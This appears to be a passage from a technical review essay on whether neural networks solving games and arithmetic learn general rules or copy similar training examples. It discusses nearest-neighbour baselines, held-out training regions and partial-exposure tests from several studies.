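Zizzo and Sgroi also looked for features of games that make the networks' answers better or worse. For each test game, they averaged the errors of the thirty networks, then used a regression to estimate how this average changes with one feature while the others stay the same. Some of the features indicated whether a method gives the same answer as the equilibrium.

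| Method that agrees with the equilibrium | Change in the networks' error | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | −0.134 | 0.017 |
| Naive | −0.100 | 0.011 |
| Nearest neighbour | −0.079 | 0.009 |
| Row with the highest single payoff | −0.031 | 0.010 |

The networks made smaller errors when the nearest-neighbour predictor gave the right answer, even after allowing for the other features. Zizzo and Sgroi concluded that nearest-neighbour effects exist but are limited. They rejected the hypothesis that the three largest effects were equal (p < 0.02).

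That test shows that the three effects are not all the same, but not which ones differ. The effects of L2 and nearest neighbour probably do differ, because their estimates are far apart. The gap between Naive and nearest neighbour is only about 1.5 times its standard error, if the two estimates are independent, so it is unclear which effect is larger. Nearest neighbour also has a larger effect than any of the dominance measures in the regression, whose effects range from −0.034 to −0.044. A reader who accepts the Naive result as evidence about how the network works has nearly as much reason to accept the nearest-neighbour result.

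Both are open to the same doubt. If a game's nearest neighbour has the same equilibrium action, the game is probably far from any boundary where that action changes, so small changes in payoffs would not alter it. Any method whose output changes gradually with the payoffs will do better on such games than on those near a boundary, even if it does not compare games. The regression controls for several properties of each game, but not for its distance from such a boundary.

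The payoffs themselves had larger effects. Raising the player's own equilibrium payoff by 0.5 lowered the error by about 0.2, more than any of the methods in the table. The error rose with temptation, the payoff a player could get by abandoning their equilibrium action while the opponent kept to theirs. Neither would affect an exact procedure for finding equilibria, since an equilibrium with low payoffs is still an equilibrium. L2 doesn't fully explain these effects, because they remain after the regression controls for it. The networks seem to have learned a mixture of tendencies, including a general tendency to favour high payoffs.

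### Games with several equilibria

The networks had trained only on games with one pure equilibrium. Zizzo and Sgroi then gave them 1,900 games with two pure equilibria and 100 with three, which have no single correct answer, to see whether different networks would choose the same equilibrium.

This test used two groups of thirty networks. The networks in one group all trained on the same 2,000 games. In the other group, each network trained on its own 2,000 games, drawn from the same source. If networks copy the most similar training game, those with the same training set should agree more than those with different training sets, because they copy from the same game. But if all the networks have learned to respond to the same general features, they should agree even when they have no training games in common.

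In both groups, networks agreed with each other far more often than if they had chosen randomly among the actions or among the equilibria. Their answers were also nearly as definite as in games with one pure equilibrium, with about 85% falling within 0.25 of an action, compared with 90% in those games. Zizzo and Sgroi inferred that networks trained on different games had learned to detect the same features. They attributed the somewhat lower agreement in the group with different training sets to a limited nearest-neighbour effect.

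Estimates based on the size of the test statistics suggest that, in games with two equilibria, two networks with definite answers chose the same action about 70% of the time if they had different training sets and nearly 80% of the time if they had the same one. Changing all 2,000 examples therefore reduced agreement by less than 10 percentage points.

This is evidence against copying, but weaker evidence than Zizzo and Sgroi suggest. They compared the networks with players who choose at random, and copiers would also agree with each other more often than random players do. Two nearest-neighbour predictors with different memories each find the equilibrium in 62.8% of ordinary test games. Because their memories come from the same source, they would agree in about 46% of those games even if their mistakes were unrelated, compared with 33% for players who guess. The networks' 70% is well above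 46%, but the 46% is for a different type of game. The networks should instead be compared with thirty nearest-neighbour predictors, each with a different memory, on the same games with several equilibria.

Copiers would also agree more if each averaged the answers of its fifty closest games, because replacing one sample with another would then change their predictions less. The result is therefore better evidence against copying a single game than against taking a weighted sum over many.

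A further regression examined which actions the networks favoured in these games. Agreement with L2 had the largest coefficient, about 1, followed by Naive at 0.5 to 0.65, and no other method exceeded about 0.23. L2 also had the largest effect in 2,000 games with no pure equilibrium, where the networks still gave definite answers 83% of the time. The networks' tendencies thus carried over to types of games not used in training. But the published results of these regressions include no nearest-neighbour variable, so they don't show how well the most similar training game would have predicted the same choices.

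### How good a benchmark is nearest neighbour?

Zizzo and Sgroi acknowledge "two limitations" of their nearest-neighbour result but don't list them. They may mean the two qualifications they give just before this remark, that partial nearest-neighbour effects can't be excluded and that the result applies to a training set of 2,000 games. The later versions give the comparison less prominence. The abstracts of *Strategy Learning in 3x3 Games by Neural Networks* (Sgroi and Zizzo, 2002) and the 2009 version both describe the networks' rules as close to Naive and the best response to it, and neither mentions nearest neighbour.

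With only 2,000 stored games, the closest one is usually not very close, so the nearest-neighbour predictor is a weak baseline. Zizzo and Sgroi tested only one training-set size. A better experiment would vary the number of games and check whether the networks' choices match those of a predictor storing the same games. If the two made the same mistakes with 500 games but not with 5,000, that would suggest the networks had moved from copying to something more general.

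Their predictor also treats a game with its rows or columns in a different order as a different game. The order makes no strategic difference, because swapping the top and bottom rows just moves the equilibrium action with them. The three rows can be arranged in six ways and the three columns in six, so each solved game provides 36 solved games without any further solving. Ganzfried, in *Learning Nash equilibrium strategies in games*, makes the related point that permuting players or payoffs could turn one solved game into many training examples. A predictor that used all 36 arrangements would have 72,000 stored games. With eighteen payoffs, however, the typical gap in each payoff between a new game and the closest stored one would fall only from about 0.23 to about 0.19, so copying would become only a little more accurate.

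The networks had no built-in knowledge that reordering the actions leaves a game unchanged either, and they don't seem to have fully learned it. In the regression on errors, their error was 0.03 to 0.04 higher when the equilibrium action was the top or middle row than when it was the bottom row. The code for the bottom row is (0, 0), and Zizzo and Sgroi suggest that the networks had more practice producing zeros than ones. Whatever the reason, a rule about payoffs and opponents shouldn't depend on where a row appears in the table. Marris, Gemp and colleagues later removed this problem by building an equivariant network for solving games, in which reordering the actions in the input reorders the output in the same way.

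The most important limitation is the similarity measure, which counts irrelevant payoffs as heavily as decisive ones. Spiliopoulos objects more generally to models in which the researcher chooses the measure in advance, and argues that similarity should emerge from learning. In the later *Transfer of conflict and cooperation from experienced games to new games*, Spiliopoulos (2015) distinguishes superficial transfer, in which behaviour carries over because two games have similar payoffs, from deep transfer, in which it carries over because they have similar incentives. The nearest-neighbour predictor represents only superficial transfer. Spiliopoulos reports that networks trained on 3×3 games developed their own similarity measure, based on the number and type of equilibria. A network that uses such a measure would score poorly on the payoff-distance test of copying, even though similarity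 between games would describe its behaviour well.

### Networks that learn without equilibrium answers

Spiliopoulos trained networks without the answers that Zizzo and Sgroi had supplied, which helps test whether L2 emerged only because it approximates those answers so well. In the main simulation, ten networks played one another for a million rounds, with a new random game and new opponents each time. After every round, each network adjusted its weights towards the action that would have been best against the one its opponent had just taken. The games could have any number of equilibria, and the networks received no information about where the equilibria were.

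By the end of training, pairs of networks jointly played the equilibrium in 62% of 3×3 games with a single pure equilibrium. If the two players' choices are independent, each played its part of the equilibrium about 79% of the time. Across all types of games, L2 matched 72.8% of the networks' choices and Naive matched 58.2%. Naive explained the networks' behaviour better until roughly the 100,000th round, and L2 did after that. This order makes sense because L2 best responds to Naive opponents, which helps only once there are enough of them.

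Spiliopoulos also tested L3, the best response to an L2 player, and L4, the best response to an L3 player. In games with one pure equilibrium, L2 matched 83.2% of the network's choices, L3 85.9% and L4 87.6%. Zizzo and Sgroi left L3 and L4 out of their comparison, so L2 was the best description among the methods they tried, but a deeper rule might have done better. These match rates also need a correction for chance, since methods that take more steps may match the network's choices more often just because they find the equilibrium more often.

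Another simulation gives clearer evidence that the networks used the opponent's payoffs. Spiliopoulos put networks of different sizes in the same population and looked at games in which the opponent had a dominant action. The largest network, with three hidden layers of 50 nodes, chose the best response to that action 77% of the time. A network with no hidden layer did so only 46% of the time. Without a hidden layer, a network can only add up weighted payoffs, so the weight it gives its own payoffs in a column can't depend on how attractive that column is to the opponent. Even the smallest network played its own dominant action 88% of the time, since finding that action doesn't require the opponent's payoffs.

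Spiliopoulos didn't run a nearest-neighbour predictor on these games, so the simulations don't measure copying, but they do make simple copying a less natural explanation. The recorded answer for each game depended on what an opponent did at the time, and the opponents kept changing as they learned. A predictor that copied from the whole history would often return a best response to how the opponents used to play.

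### The claim that networks cannot learn equilibrium play

Zizzo and Sgroi argued that a network trained by backpropagation will almost surely fail to learn a general procedure for finding equilibria, and will instead settle on a rule of thumb that works in some games. If this were right, such a network would almost surely be using a rule of thumb even when it plays well.

Zizzo and Sgroi start from a 1989 proof by Hornik, Stinchcombe and White that a network with a single hidden layer and enough nodes can approximate a very wide range of functions as closely as anyone likes. Suitable weights for finding equilibria therefore exist, but training may not reach them. Because backpropagation moves in small steps, it can stop at a local minimum, a set of weights that no small change improves although much better weights exist elsewhere. The number of local minima can grow exponentially with the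 number of weights. Zizzo and Sgroi also cite a theorem that training problems of this type are NP-hard, which means that no known method solves them quickly in every case. They conclude that backpropagation won't learn the equilibrium procedure in a reasonable time.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because NP-hardness concerns the worst case, which here means finding the best weights for any set of examples, including sets with no pattern. Examples that follow a simple rule may be much easier to fit. The rule here is simple, since a program can find the pure equilibria of a 3×3 game by checking nine cells, which Zizzo and Sgroi themselves call trivial. Even if there are many local minima, training won't necessarily stop at a bad one, because many may be nearly as good as the best.

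Their own results suggest that the obstacle was generalising to new games rather than local minima. Networks stuck in poor local minima would have continued to make mistakes on the training games, but the training error fell below 0.02, which means that the networks reproduced the training answers almost exactly. They failed on new games because many different sets of weights fit the 2,000 examples, and training found one that didn't give the right answer everywhere else. The natural remedy is more data or a better design. A more powerful search for weights that fit the same examples would not help much.

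Ganzfried found the same pattern in a small experiment with solved games. In two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss, a network trained on 9,500 games predicted the equilibrium probability of an action with an average error of 0.009 on training games and 0.057 on new ones. Always giving the same answer produced an error of about 0.31. In three-player games, the network fitted its training examples but generalised poorly, with an error of 0.062 on training games and 0.324 on new ones, compared with 0.383 for a constant answer. Training on a larger set of 100,000 games did not seem to improve the three-player result.

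The general claim has since turned out to be false. Spiliopoulos trained networks with ordinary backpropagation. In 2×2 games with one pure equilibrium, each network played its equilibrium strategy about 98% of the time, and both networks in a pair did so together almost 96% of the time. Condorelli and Furlan's networks later came close to equilibrium play in 3×3 games too. In the abstract of their 2009 journal version, Sgroi and Zizzo still cited existing research as suggesting that finding an equilibrium in a new game is too difficult for a neural network.

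This doesn't invalidate the measurements. Networks with a first hidden layer of 36 nodes, trained on 2,000 games, did learn to play closer to L2 than to equilibrium. But that result covers only one network size and one amount of training, and a network trained on thousands of times as many examples may not rely on the same rule of thumb.

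## Removing or transforming parts of the training set

If a network copies from similar training games, it should do worse when those games are removed. Researchers can test this by training a network without the games from one region of the space of possible games and then testing it on that region. A network that follows a rule about payoffs should play as well as it would with the full training set, provided that the remaining games are enough to learn the rule. Researchers can also keep the training set and change the test games so that they look unlike any training game but keep their original solutions.

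### Two networks and a billion games

Condorelli and Furlan ran both kinds of test on their pairs of networks, which learn by playing each other and reducing their own squared regret. One network is always the row player and the other the column player, and at each step both receive the same 128 random games. When the networks maximised payoffs directly, play never settled. Squared regret makes each adjustment proportional to the regret, so the adjustments shrink as play approaches an equilibrium.

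Each network for 3×3 games has eight hidden layers of 512 nodes and about 1.85 million weights. On new games, the networks' average regret is 0.012 according to the paper's results table, but below 0.01 according to its introduction. The average is 0.006 in games with at least one pure equilibrium and 0.034 in games with only a mixed one.

In 3×3 games with one pure equilibrium, the two networks jointly play it 96% of the time. Spiliopoulos had found 62% on the same measure, in work published in a journal in 2011. Condorelli and Furlan read the earlier work as concluding that networks learn rules of thumb instead of equilibrium play, and suggest that limited computing power was the reason. The 2009 working paper left open whether play would eventually converge. Payoffs in the 3×3 simulation were still rising when training stopped after a million rounds, and Spiliopoulos planned a longer run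 to find out. In 2×2 games, the subject of a 2012 article, payoffs had already levelled off.

Condorelli and Furlan's experiment is roughly that longer run, with a thousand times as many games and about 300 times as many weights. Their networks also received the opponent's full mixed strategy, whereas Spiliopoulos's received only the action the opponent took. This difference probably matters less, because Condorelli and Furlan's 2×2 networks still learned pure equilibria when they were given only actions.

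The rise from 62% to 96% isn't evidence against copying, since a predictor that copies also improves with more training games. By a rough calculation, with a billion 2×2 games in the training set, the closest one to a new game differs from it by less than 0.01 in a typical payoff, while each player's payoffs span about 2.6 on average. Copying would therefore be nearly perfect on ordinary 2×2 test games.

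Larger games are more informative. Condorelli and Furlan also trained networks on about four billion 5×5 games, which have fifty payoffs each. By the same kind of estimate, the closest training game to a new 5×5 game differs from it by about 0.7 standard deviations in each payoff. At a similar relative distance, the nearest-neighbour predictor of the previous section found the equilibrium action in only 62.8% of 3×3 games. Yet the 5×5 networks had an average regret of 0.03, compared with 0.17 for random play, which copying the single closest game is unlikely to explain.

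### Rescaled and shifted payoffs

In the training games, each player's payoffs averaged zero and had a fixed overall spread. For their first out-of-distribution test, Condorelli and Furlan took 2×2 test games, multiplied each player's payoffs by a random number between 1 and 2, and added a random number between −2 and 2. These changes don't affect best responses or equilibria, but the resulting games could not have appeared in training. The networks' average regret was 0.005, compared with 0.001 on the original games and 0.26 for random play.

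Condorelli and Furlan argue that a network that had merely stored a fine grid of training examples would probably do badly on games like these. But a nearest-neighbour predictor would do well. Let p be a player's four payoffs before the change, q the same player's payoffs in a stored game, a the multiplier and b the added number. Since p and q each sum to 0 and their squares each sum to 4, the squared distance is

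Σ (apₖ + b − qₖ)² = 4a² + 4b² + 4 − 2a Σ pₖqₖ

Only the last term depends on the stored game, and the distance is smallest for the stored payoffs that were already closest to p. Using different multipliers for the two players changes how much each player's payoffs count, but with so many stored games the predictor would still find an excellent match. The test therefore shows that the networks can handle unfamiliar payoff sizes, but not whether they do so by applying a rule or by copying.

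### Training on a quarter of all games

In the second test, Condorelli and Furlan trained 2×2 networks on a quarter of all possible games and tested them on the other three quarters. They did this for three different quarters.

The first quarter contains the games in which each player's average payoff is higher when the opponent chooses action 2. A player's best response depends on how their own actions compare against the same opponent action, so adding a constant to all their payoffs against that action doesn't change the best response. Every game left out therefore has a strategically equivalent game in the training set.

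In the second quarter, action 1 is never dominant for the column player, and the quarter lacks half of the situations with several equilibria or only a mixed equilibrium. In the third quarter, action 1 is never dominant for either player, and most of those situations are missing.

| Training games | Networks' average regret on the other games | Copying the nearest training game (rough estimate) |
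|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 0.007 | close to 0 |
| Second quarter | 0.036 | 0.07 |
| Third quarter | 0.206 | 0.14 |

Random play has an average regret of about 0.26. The last column is an unpublished estimate of the regret of a predictor that copies both players' equilibrium strategies from the closest training game. The estimate assumes that the restricted players in the second and third quarters always have a higher average payoff from action 2.

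That assumption follows the paper's main text. The formula in its appendix defines the quarters differently. It would keep some games in which action 1 is dominant and remove every game with only a mixed equilibrium from the third quarter. The results fit the main text better. The averages for the different types of game combine to 0.206 if 12.6% of the test games have only a mixed equilibrium, as in the full set of games. Under the appendix's formula, that share would be about a sixth and the overall average about 0.23.

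Like the rescaling test, the first result doesn't show whether the network recalls similar examples or reasons about strategies. The smallest change that turns a left-out game into a training game is to make a player's average payoff the same against each of the opponent's two actions. This leaves all best responses unchanged, so a network that copied the answer from the closest training game would be right.

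The second result is better evidence that the networks learned a rule. The column network was never trained on a game in which its action 1 was dominant, yet the pair's regret was only about half what copying would produce.

### Why the third quarter failed

The networks trained on the third quarter did worse than the estimate for copying, and the failure was uneven:

| Type of test game | Networks' average regret | Random play |
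|---|---|---|
| Only a mixed equilibrium | 0.513 | 0.154 |
| One pure equilibrium | 0.186 | 0.295 |
| Several equilibria | 0.021 | 0.154 |

The figure of 0.513 probably arose because the networks chose definite actions where they should have mixed, which is a simpler explanation than that they learned something perverse. In a 2×2 game with only a mixed equilibrium, one player would gain by switching in every cell. If both players choose definite actions, the loss averages about 0.55 of that player's payoff range. Random play does better because it hedges.

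The networks weren't copying the closest training game by payoff distance. For most of these games, the closest training game also has only a mixed equilibrium, so a nearest-neighbour predictor would have predicted a mixed strategy, with a regret of about 0.13. Even under the appendix's formula, the figure would be about a third.

Condorelli and Furlan conclude that networks can learn from a small part of the space of games, but that the choice of part is crucial. This is compatible with rule learning, because several rules can fit the same examples. In the third quarter, action 1 is never dominant, so if it is better against one of the opponent's actions, action 2 must be better against the other. A network could therefore make one comparison and infer the other. A network that had learned this shortcut would be following an unintended rule, which is correct for every training game but fails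 when action 1 is dominant.

A supporter of the similarity account can reply that the networks had no relevant experience. The estimates above cover only one similarity measure, and a network that combines many training games using its own measure might fail in the same way. The test can't distinguish between the two accounts, because both predict failure when the training games lack what the test requires.

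Each network's regret also depends on how the other plays. If the row network plays a dominated action, a column network whose strategy is suited to sensible play will have regret too. Playing each network against one trained on all games would show which of them had failed to generalise. In the games with several equilibria, the regret of 0.021 means that the networks nearly always found an equilibrium, but their strategies differed greatly from those of the networks trained on all games. They had apparently reached a different equilibrium in many of these games.

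### Transformed games with a nearest-neighbour comparison

An earlier experiment did include a nearest-neighbour predictor. Spiliopoulos (2009), in *Learning backward induction*, trained networks on games with two stages, each with two actions per player. If both players choose a particular action in the first stage, they go on to the second; otherwise the game ends. The correct method is backward induction: solving the second stage, then treating its solution as one of the outcomes of the first stage.

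The networks had to pick the equilibrium from seven outcomes. Spiliopoulos tested them on new games of the same kind and on three transformed versions. The "truncated" version replaces the second stage with its solution and sets its other payoffs to zero. The "moved" version puts the payoffs of a truncated game into the second stage. The third version keeps only the second stage, with zeros in the first.

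| Test games | Network with one hidden layer | Nearest neighbour | Outcome with the highest total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 71% | 54% | 61% |
| Truncated | 76% | 48% | 70% |
| Moved | 73% | 57% | 70% |
| Second stage only | 74% | 56% | 66% |

Truncation makes a game easier, because there are fewer plausible outcomes and the second stage is already solved. On truncated games, the network and the simple rule of picking the highest total payoff both improved. The nearest-neighbour predictor got worse, presumably because all the zeros made the closest training game less useful for prediction.

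This is evidence against copying, but it doesn't show that the networks had learned backward induction. A player who uses backward induction makes the same choices in a game and its truncated version, while the networks changed their choice in about 23% of cases. Moving the truncated game into the second stage changed their choice in about 31% of cases. Linear discriminant analysis, a statistical method that only adds up weighted payoffs, scored 71% to 73% on the four tests, about as well as the networks. The networks had probably learned a general preference for high payoffs, which carries over to transformed games better than stored answers do.

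### Reordered actions and swapped roles

As noted in the previous section, reordering the actions in a payoff table reorders the equilibrium in the same way but does not otherwise change it. *Are Equivariant Equilibrium Approximators Beneficial?* (2023) states this as a lemma that also covers mixed and approximate equilibria.

Condorelli and Furlan checked whether their networks respected this symmetry, using games with several pure equilibria. They presented each 3×3 game in all 36 orders and measured how far the network's strategy moved from its average, on a scale from 0 (identical strategies) to 1 (no action in common). The average distance was 0.039 in the appendix's text and 0.056 in its table. When they swapped the players' roles and compared the two networks, the distance was 0.054 or 0.071. In 2×2 games, all these figures were below 0.01.

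The networks had no built-in knowledge of either symmetry, so they learned it approximately from the data. A predictor that copied from similar examples would also pass the symmetry tests in 2×2 games, because random training games favour no particular order and leave few gaps in the range of possible games. Matching the 3×3 results by simple copying would be harder but not impossible.

Condorelli and Furlan also changed the payoffs in ways that preserve best responses but can move a game far from the original in payoff distance. In 3×3 games, the networks' strategies moved by 0.058 according to the paper's text, but by 0.129 according to its table. If the larger figure is correct, payoff changes that shouldn't matter still had a noticeable effect.

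Other researchers build the symmetry into the network. The Neural Equilibrium Solver, which Marris, Gemp and colleagues presented in *Turbocharging Solution Concepts* (2022), applies the same weights to every cell of the payoff table. Each layer combines a cell's value with pooled values, such as totals for its row and column. Reordering the rows reorders the totals in the same way, so the output is reordered to match. The number of weights doesn't depend on the size of the game, so one network can handle games with different numbers of actions. *NfgTransformer* (2024) builds the same symmetries into a transformer, the type of network used in current language models.

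With such a design, training on one 3×3 game has the same effect as training on all 36 of its reorderings, or 72 if the players can also swap roles. A 5×5 game has 14,400 reorderings. The design uses data efficiently, but it makes a removal test harder to interpret. Suppose an equivariant network were trained only on Condorelli and Furlan's third quarter. Relabelling turns a test game in which action 1 is dominant into one in which action 2 is dominant, and the training set has many of those. The network might then pass the test by recalling a relabelled training game. Its designers would have supplied the rule that order doesn't matter, and the test would not show how the network had learned the rest.

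### Removing squares from an addition table

Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, applied the removal test to arithmetic. The two numbers in each addition problem ran from 0 to 99, giving a grid of 10,000 problems. They removed a square of 441 neighbouring problems, such as those with both numbers from 40 to 60, and trained the language model GPT-2 on the rest. Every number still appeared in the training set.

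When Hu and colleagues instead chose the test problems at random, training on 70% of the grid was enough for 100% accuracy. With the square removed, the model trained on over 95% of the problems but failed on many of the rest. It answered correctly near the edge of the square and wrongly in the middle, leaving a "hole" in the grid of correct answers. Holes also appeared in modular addition, base-9 addition, a linear formula and word problems about chickens and rabbits. Larger squares lowered accuracy, while a square with sides of 10 produced no hole. Hu and colleagues concluded that transformers rely on similar cases. By this they mean that removing nearby examples harms performance, not that the model looks up stored examples.

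The holes are good evidence that the model hadn't learned general addition. They don't show that it copied answers, because neighbouring problems usually have different answers. The model must have extended a pattern over a short distance to succeed near the edges of the holes.

A second experiment, in which Hu and colleagues trained models to write out the addition digit by digit in a scratchpad before answering, complicates the conclusion. The regions where the models failed became triangles. With the square removed from the training set, the model could solve 42 + 43 but not 47 + 48. The tens column of 42 + 43 requires only 4 + 4, which the model had seen in the units column. The tens column of 47 + 48 requires 4 + 4 + 1, a step that no training example contained.

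Hu and colleagues count this as case-based too, because the model recites steps it has seen. But the model also applied a step from the units column in the tens column, and combined it with other steps to solve a problem far from any training example. By their definition, a model reasons by rules if it needs only a finite set of basic facts that a reasonable training set can cover. Single-digit addition with an optional carry has only 200 such facts. The scratchpad model therefore seems to fall between the two accounts, because it remembers steps but combines them in a fairly general way.

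They also improved generalisation to longer numbers by putting a program for addition in the input and training models to quote and follow its instructions at every step. After training on 100 examples with numbers of up to five digits, GPT-3.5 added twelve-digit numbers with over 95% accuracy.

### Transformers that learn to carry

Other transformers do learn a general procedure for addition. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a small two-layer transformer to add five-digit numbers with 99.9999% accuracy, then worked out how it added them. The hard part is the first digit of the answer, which the model must produce before the others. In 44444 + 55556, that digit depends on a carry that starts in the units column and passes through every other column.

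The model sorts each pair of digits into one of three classes. A sum of 10 or more always produces a carry, a sum of 8 or less never does, and a sum of 9 does only if a carry arrives from the right. Combining these classes across the columns gives the correct carry for every digit. In the example, the units column produces a carry and every other column adds up to 9, so the carry reaches the front and the answer begins with 1.

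Quirke and colleagues tested this account by replacing the output of individual parts of the network with its average and checking which answers went wrong. They found the same algorithm in seven models that had different starting weights and handled numbers of up to ten digits. Memory of whole problems can't explain the accuracy, because the five-digit model trained on about two million of the ten billion possible problems.

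This doesn't directly contradict Hu and colleagues, because Quirke and colleagues didn't remove any region from the training data, and even added extra examples of rare cases, such as long chains of carries. Their result shows that a transformer can use a general procedure, whereas Hu and colleagues tested whether it would still learn that procedure from examples with a gap. Earlier researchers had found that small transformers solve modular addition by treating numbers as angles. When Hu and colleagues repeated that set-up with a region removed, accuracy on the missing problems stayed well below accuracy on the training problems. A model may therefore need examples from every region to learn a rule, even if it doesn't use those examples afterwards.

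### Choosing what to remove

Later work has made the test more precise. *Reasoning is Periodicity?* (2025) uses the same squares of 441 problems to compare a standard transformer with one redesigned to represent repeating patterns. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) explains why removing problems at random is a weak test. If a fifth of all two-digit additions are removed at random, the rest still contain every single-digit step, with and without a carry, so a simple table of those steps solves every missing problem. The same table fails when researchers remove all problems with a particular pair of units digits or a particular pattern of carries. A model that passes only the random test might have learned no more than the table.

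The table also helps identify why a model fails. Two-digit problems already contain every step, so a model that has trained on all of them and still fails on three-digit problems must have trouble putting the steps together.

*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) goes further by testing a rule for which similarity gives the wrong answer. In its first task, each cell in a pattern takes a new value that depends on whether the number of active cells in its neighbourhood is odd or even, so changing any one cell in the neighbourhood reverses the answer. If a neighbourhood is missing from training, the neighbourhoods most similar to it all have the opposite answer, and a predictor that copies them is always wrong. Small transformers still inferred the missing part of the rule. In a second task, with chains of symbolic operators, they worked out a combination of two operators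 that was absent from the training data, and again did better than every similarity-based method in the comparison.

This is the clearest evidence from a removal test that transformers can generalise by a rule, though it comes from small models and artificial tasks. The models' success also depended on how much evidence for the rule remained in the training data, which fits the difference between Condorelli and Furlan's second and third quarters. A comparable experiment with games would remove from the training set a type of game whose closest remaining neighbours have a different equilibrium, then test both the network and a nearest-neighbour predictor. Condorelli and Furlan removed whole types of game but did not run such a predictor. Spiliopoulos did run one, but kept all the types of game in the training set.

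## Tests in which similarity and rule give opposite answers

If two explanations predict the same choice, observing that choice can't tell us which is right. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, applied this principle to networks that recognise handwritten digits. Such networks can read ordinary digits almost perfectly, so ordinary digits reveal little about which network works most like human vision. The researchers therefore started with random noise and adjusted it until one network classified the image as a 7 and another as a 3. They then showed 720 such images to 30 people. Any answer a person gives counts against at least one of the two networks, and possibly both. When both networks had learned only to map images to labels, people's answers matched neither.

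Zizzo and Sgroi's random test set happened to include some games in which copying and equilibrium play led to different choices. Researchers can also construct such cases deliberately, and the best-developed method comes from experiments on categorization.

### A withheld combination of features

Dasgupta and colleagues explain their method with coloured shapes. Every green object is a "dax" and every purple object is a "fep", whatever its shape. After training, the learner has to label a green circle, which none of the three training sets contains:

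| Training condition | Training objects | Rule-based answer | Exemplar-based answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | Green diamond (dax), purple circle (fep) | Either | Either |
| Zero shot | Green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep) | Dax | Dax |
| Partial exposure | Green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep), purple circle (fep) | Dax | Either |

In the cue-conflict condition, colour and shape predict the label equally well, so the answer shows only which feature the learner prefers. People usually prefer shape. The zero-shot condition checks whether the learner can apply the colour rule to a new shape.

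Only partial exposure separates the two kinds of learner. A purple diamond and a purple circle are both feps, so a rule-based learner can conclude that shape is irrelevant. The purple diamond makes no difference to an exemplar-based learner because it has nothing in common with a green circle. The green circle is still as similar to a dax, which has the same colour, as to a fep, which has the same shape.

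Dasgupta and colleagues turn this into two measures:

feature bias = accuracy after cue conflict − 0.5

exemplar bias = accuracy after zero shot − accuracy after partial exposure

They checked the second measure on points in a plane. A linear classifier, which can draw only a straight boundary, had an exemplar bias of zero, while a method that predicts from the distance to training points had a high bias. Neural networks fell in between, and larger ones tended to have a higher bias.

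They then tested networks on film reviews and photographs of faces:

| Task | Withheld combination | Cue conflict | Zero shot | Partial exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the review positive or negative? | One sentiment with the word "film" | 19.7% | 84% | 30.1% |
| Is the person a man? | Blond men | – | 75.1% | 60.2% |
| Is the person blond? | Blond men | – | 68.2% | 49.8% |

The word "film" appears in about half of the reviews and is equally common in positive and negative ones. After zero-shot training on reviews without the word, the network performed well on reviews that contained it. After partial exposure, in which every training review with "film" had the opposite sentiment to the test reviews, accuracy fell to 30.1%. The cue-conflict score of about 19.7% shows that the network learned to detect "film" more easily than sentiment, so a purely exemplar-based network would have scored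 about the same after partial exposure. The actual score is about five sixths of the way from the score expected of a rule-based network to that expected of an exemplar-based one.

In tests on faces, the network recognised more blond men as men when its training set contained no blond people (zero shot) than when it contained blond women (partial exposure). Across six pairs of facial features, partial exposure never did significantly better than zero shot, and some exemplar bias remained even after allowing for feature bias. Dasgupta and colleagues concluded that standard networks are exemplar-based.

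However, their measure depends on how many features a learner uses and doesn't detect stored examples. After partial exposure, "green and not a circle" fits the training data as well as "green" does. A network that had learned the longer rule would call a green circle a fep and appear exemplar-based, even though it hadn't compared the circle with any particular object.

Partial exposure also creates a correlation between the irrelevant feature and the label. To check whether this correlation alone explained the drop in accuracy, Dasgupta and colleagues trained networks on other mixtures with the same correlation. Accuracy stayed much closer to the zero-shot level. But those mixtures included some examples of the withheld combination, which would also help an exemplar-based learner.

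### Examples in the prompt and examples in training

The networks in these experiments learned by adjusting their weights. A transformer can also learn from examples in its input without changing its weights, as when a user shows a language model a few solved problems. In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) ran the partial-exposure test on both kinds of learning.

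Their artificial stimuli had two features, each a list of 32 numbers. To test learning in the weights, they trained a transformer on three of the four combinations, with fixed labels. In all ten training runs, it labelled the fourth combination by the rule every time. To test learning from the prompt, they first trained a transformer on sequences in which the labels changed at random, so it had to take each label from the examples in the sequence. When the prompt contained three of the combinations, this transformer gave the rule's answer for the fourth about half the time and otherwise gave the label of the example that shared the irrelevant feature. If it had been guessing, it would have given a third label, also in the prompt, as often as each of these two.

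The first result differs from those for reviews and faces, where networks that also learned in their weights showed an exemplar bias. The studies used different types of network and different stimuli, so they don't show which difference matters.

Chan and colleagues also tested a language model with 70 billion parameters. In one version, they told the model that a red triangle is "hib", a blue square is "fep" and a red square is "hib", then asked it to name a blue triangle. The colour rule gives "fep", while the triangle's shape suggests "hib". Because the model was already biased towards colour over shape, the researchers compared its answers with those for a prompt that left out the red square. Adding the red square made colour-based answers more common, and the equivalent change for shape made shape-based answers more common, so the model was partly rule-based. A model with 7 billion parameters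 was less so, and one with 1 billion was effectively exemplar-based.

Size alone doesn't explain this, because larger transformers trained on the artificial stimuli were no more rule-based than smaller ones. Training a transformer on sequences in which only the rule gave the right answer did make it follow rules from the prompt. Chan and colleagues suggest that language contains many rule-like patterns and that only large models learn to use them.

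In later work, the contrast between weights and prompt does not always hold. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) found that large language models can generalise better from information in the prompt than from fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples). Variety in the training data also matters. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) trained small transformers on sequences produced by a fixed number of random processes. A memorising predictor would identify which of the training processes produced a new sequence, while a generalising one would use only the frequencies in the sequence itself. With an intermediate number of processes, the transformers first behaved like the generalising predictor and later moved towards the memorising one, so the same network could pass a test of generalisation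 midway through training and fail it at the end.

In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 examples in which sentiment and punctuation predicted the label equally well, then tested it on inputs where the two cues conflicted. The model strongly preferred sentiment. Instructions could shift such preferences, but strong preferences were hard to overcome. Researchers who don't measure these preferences first could easily mistake a preference for rule-following.

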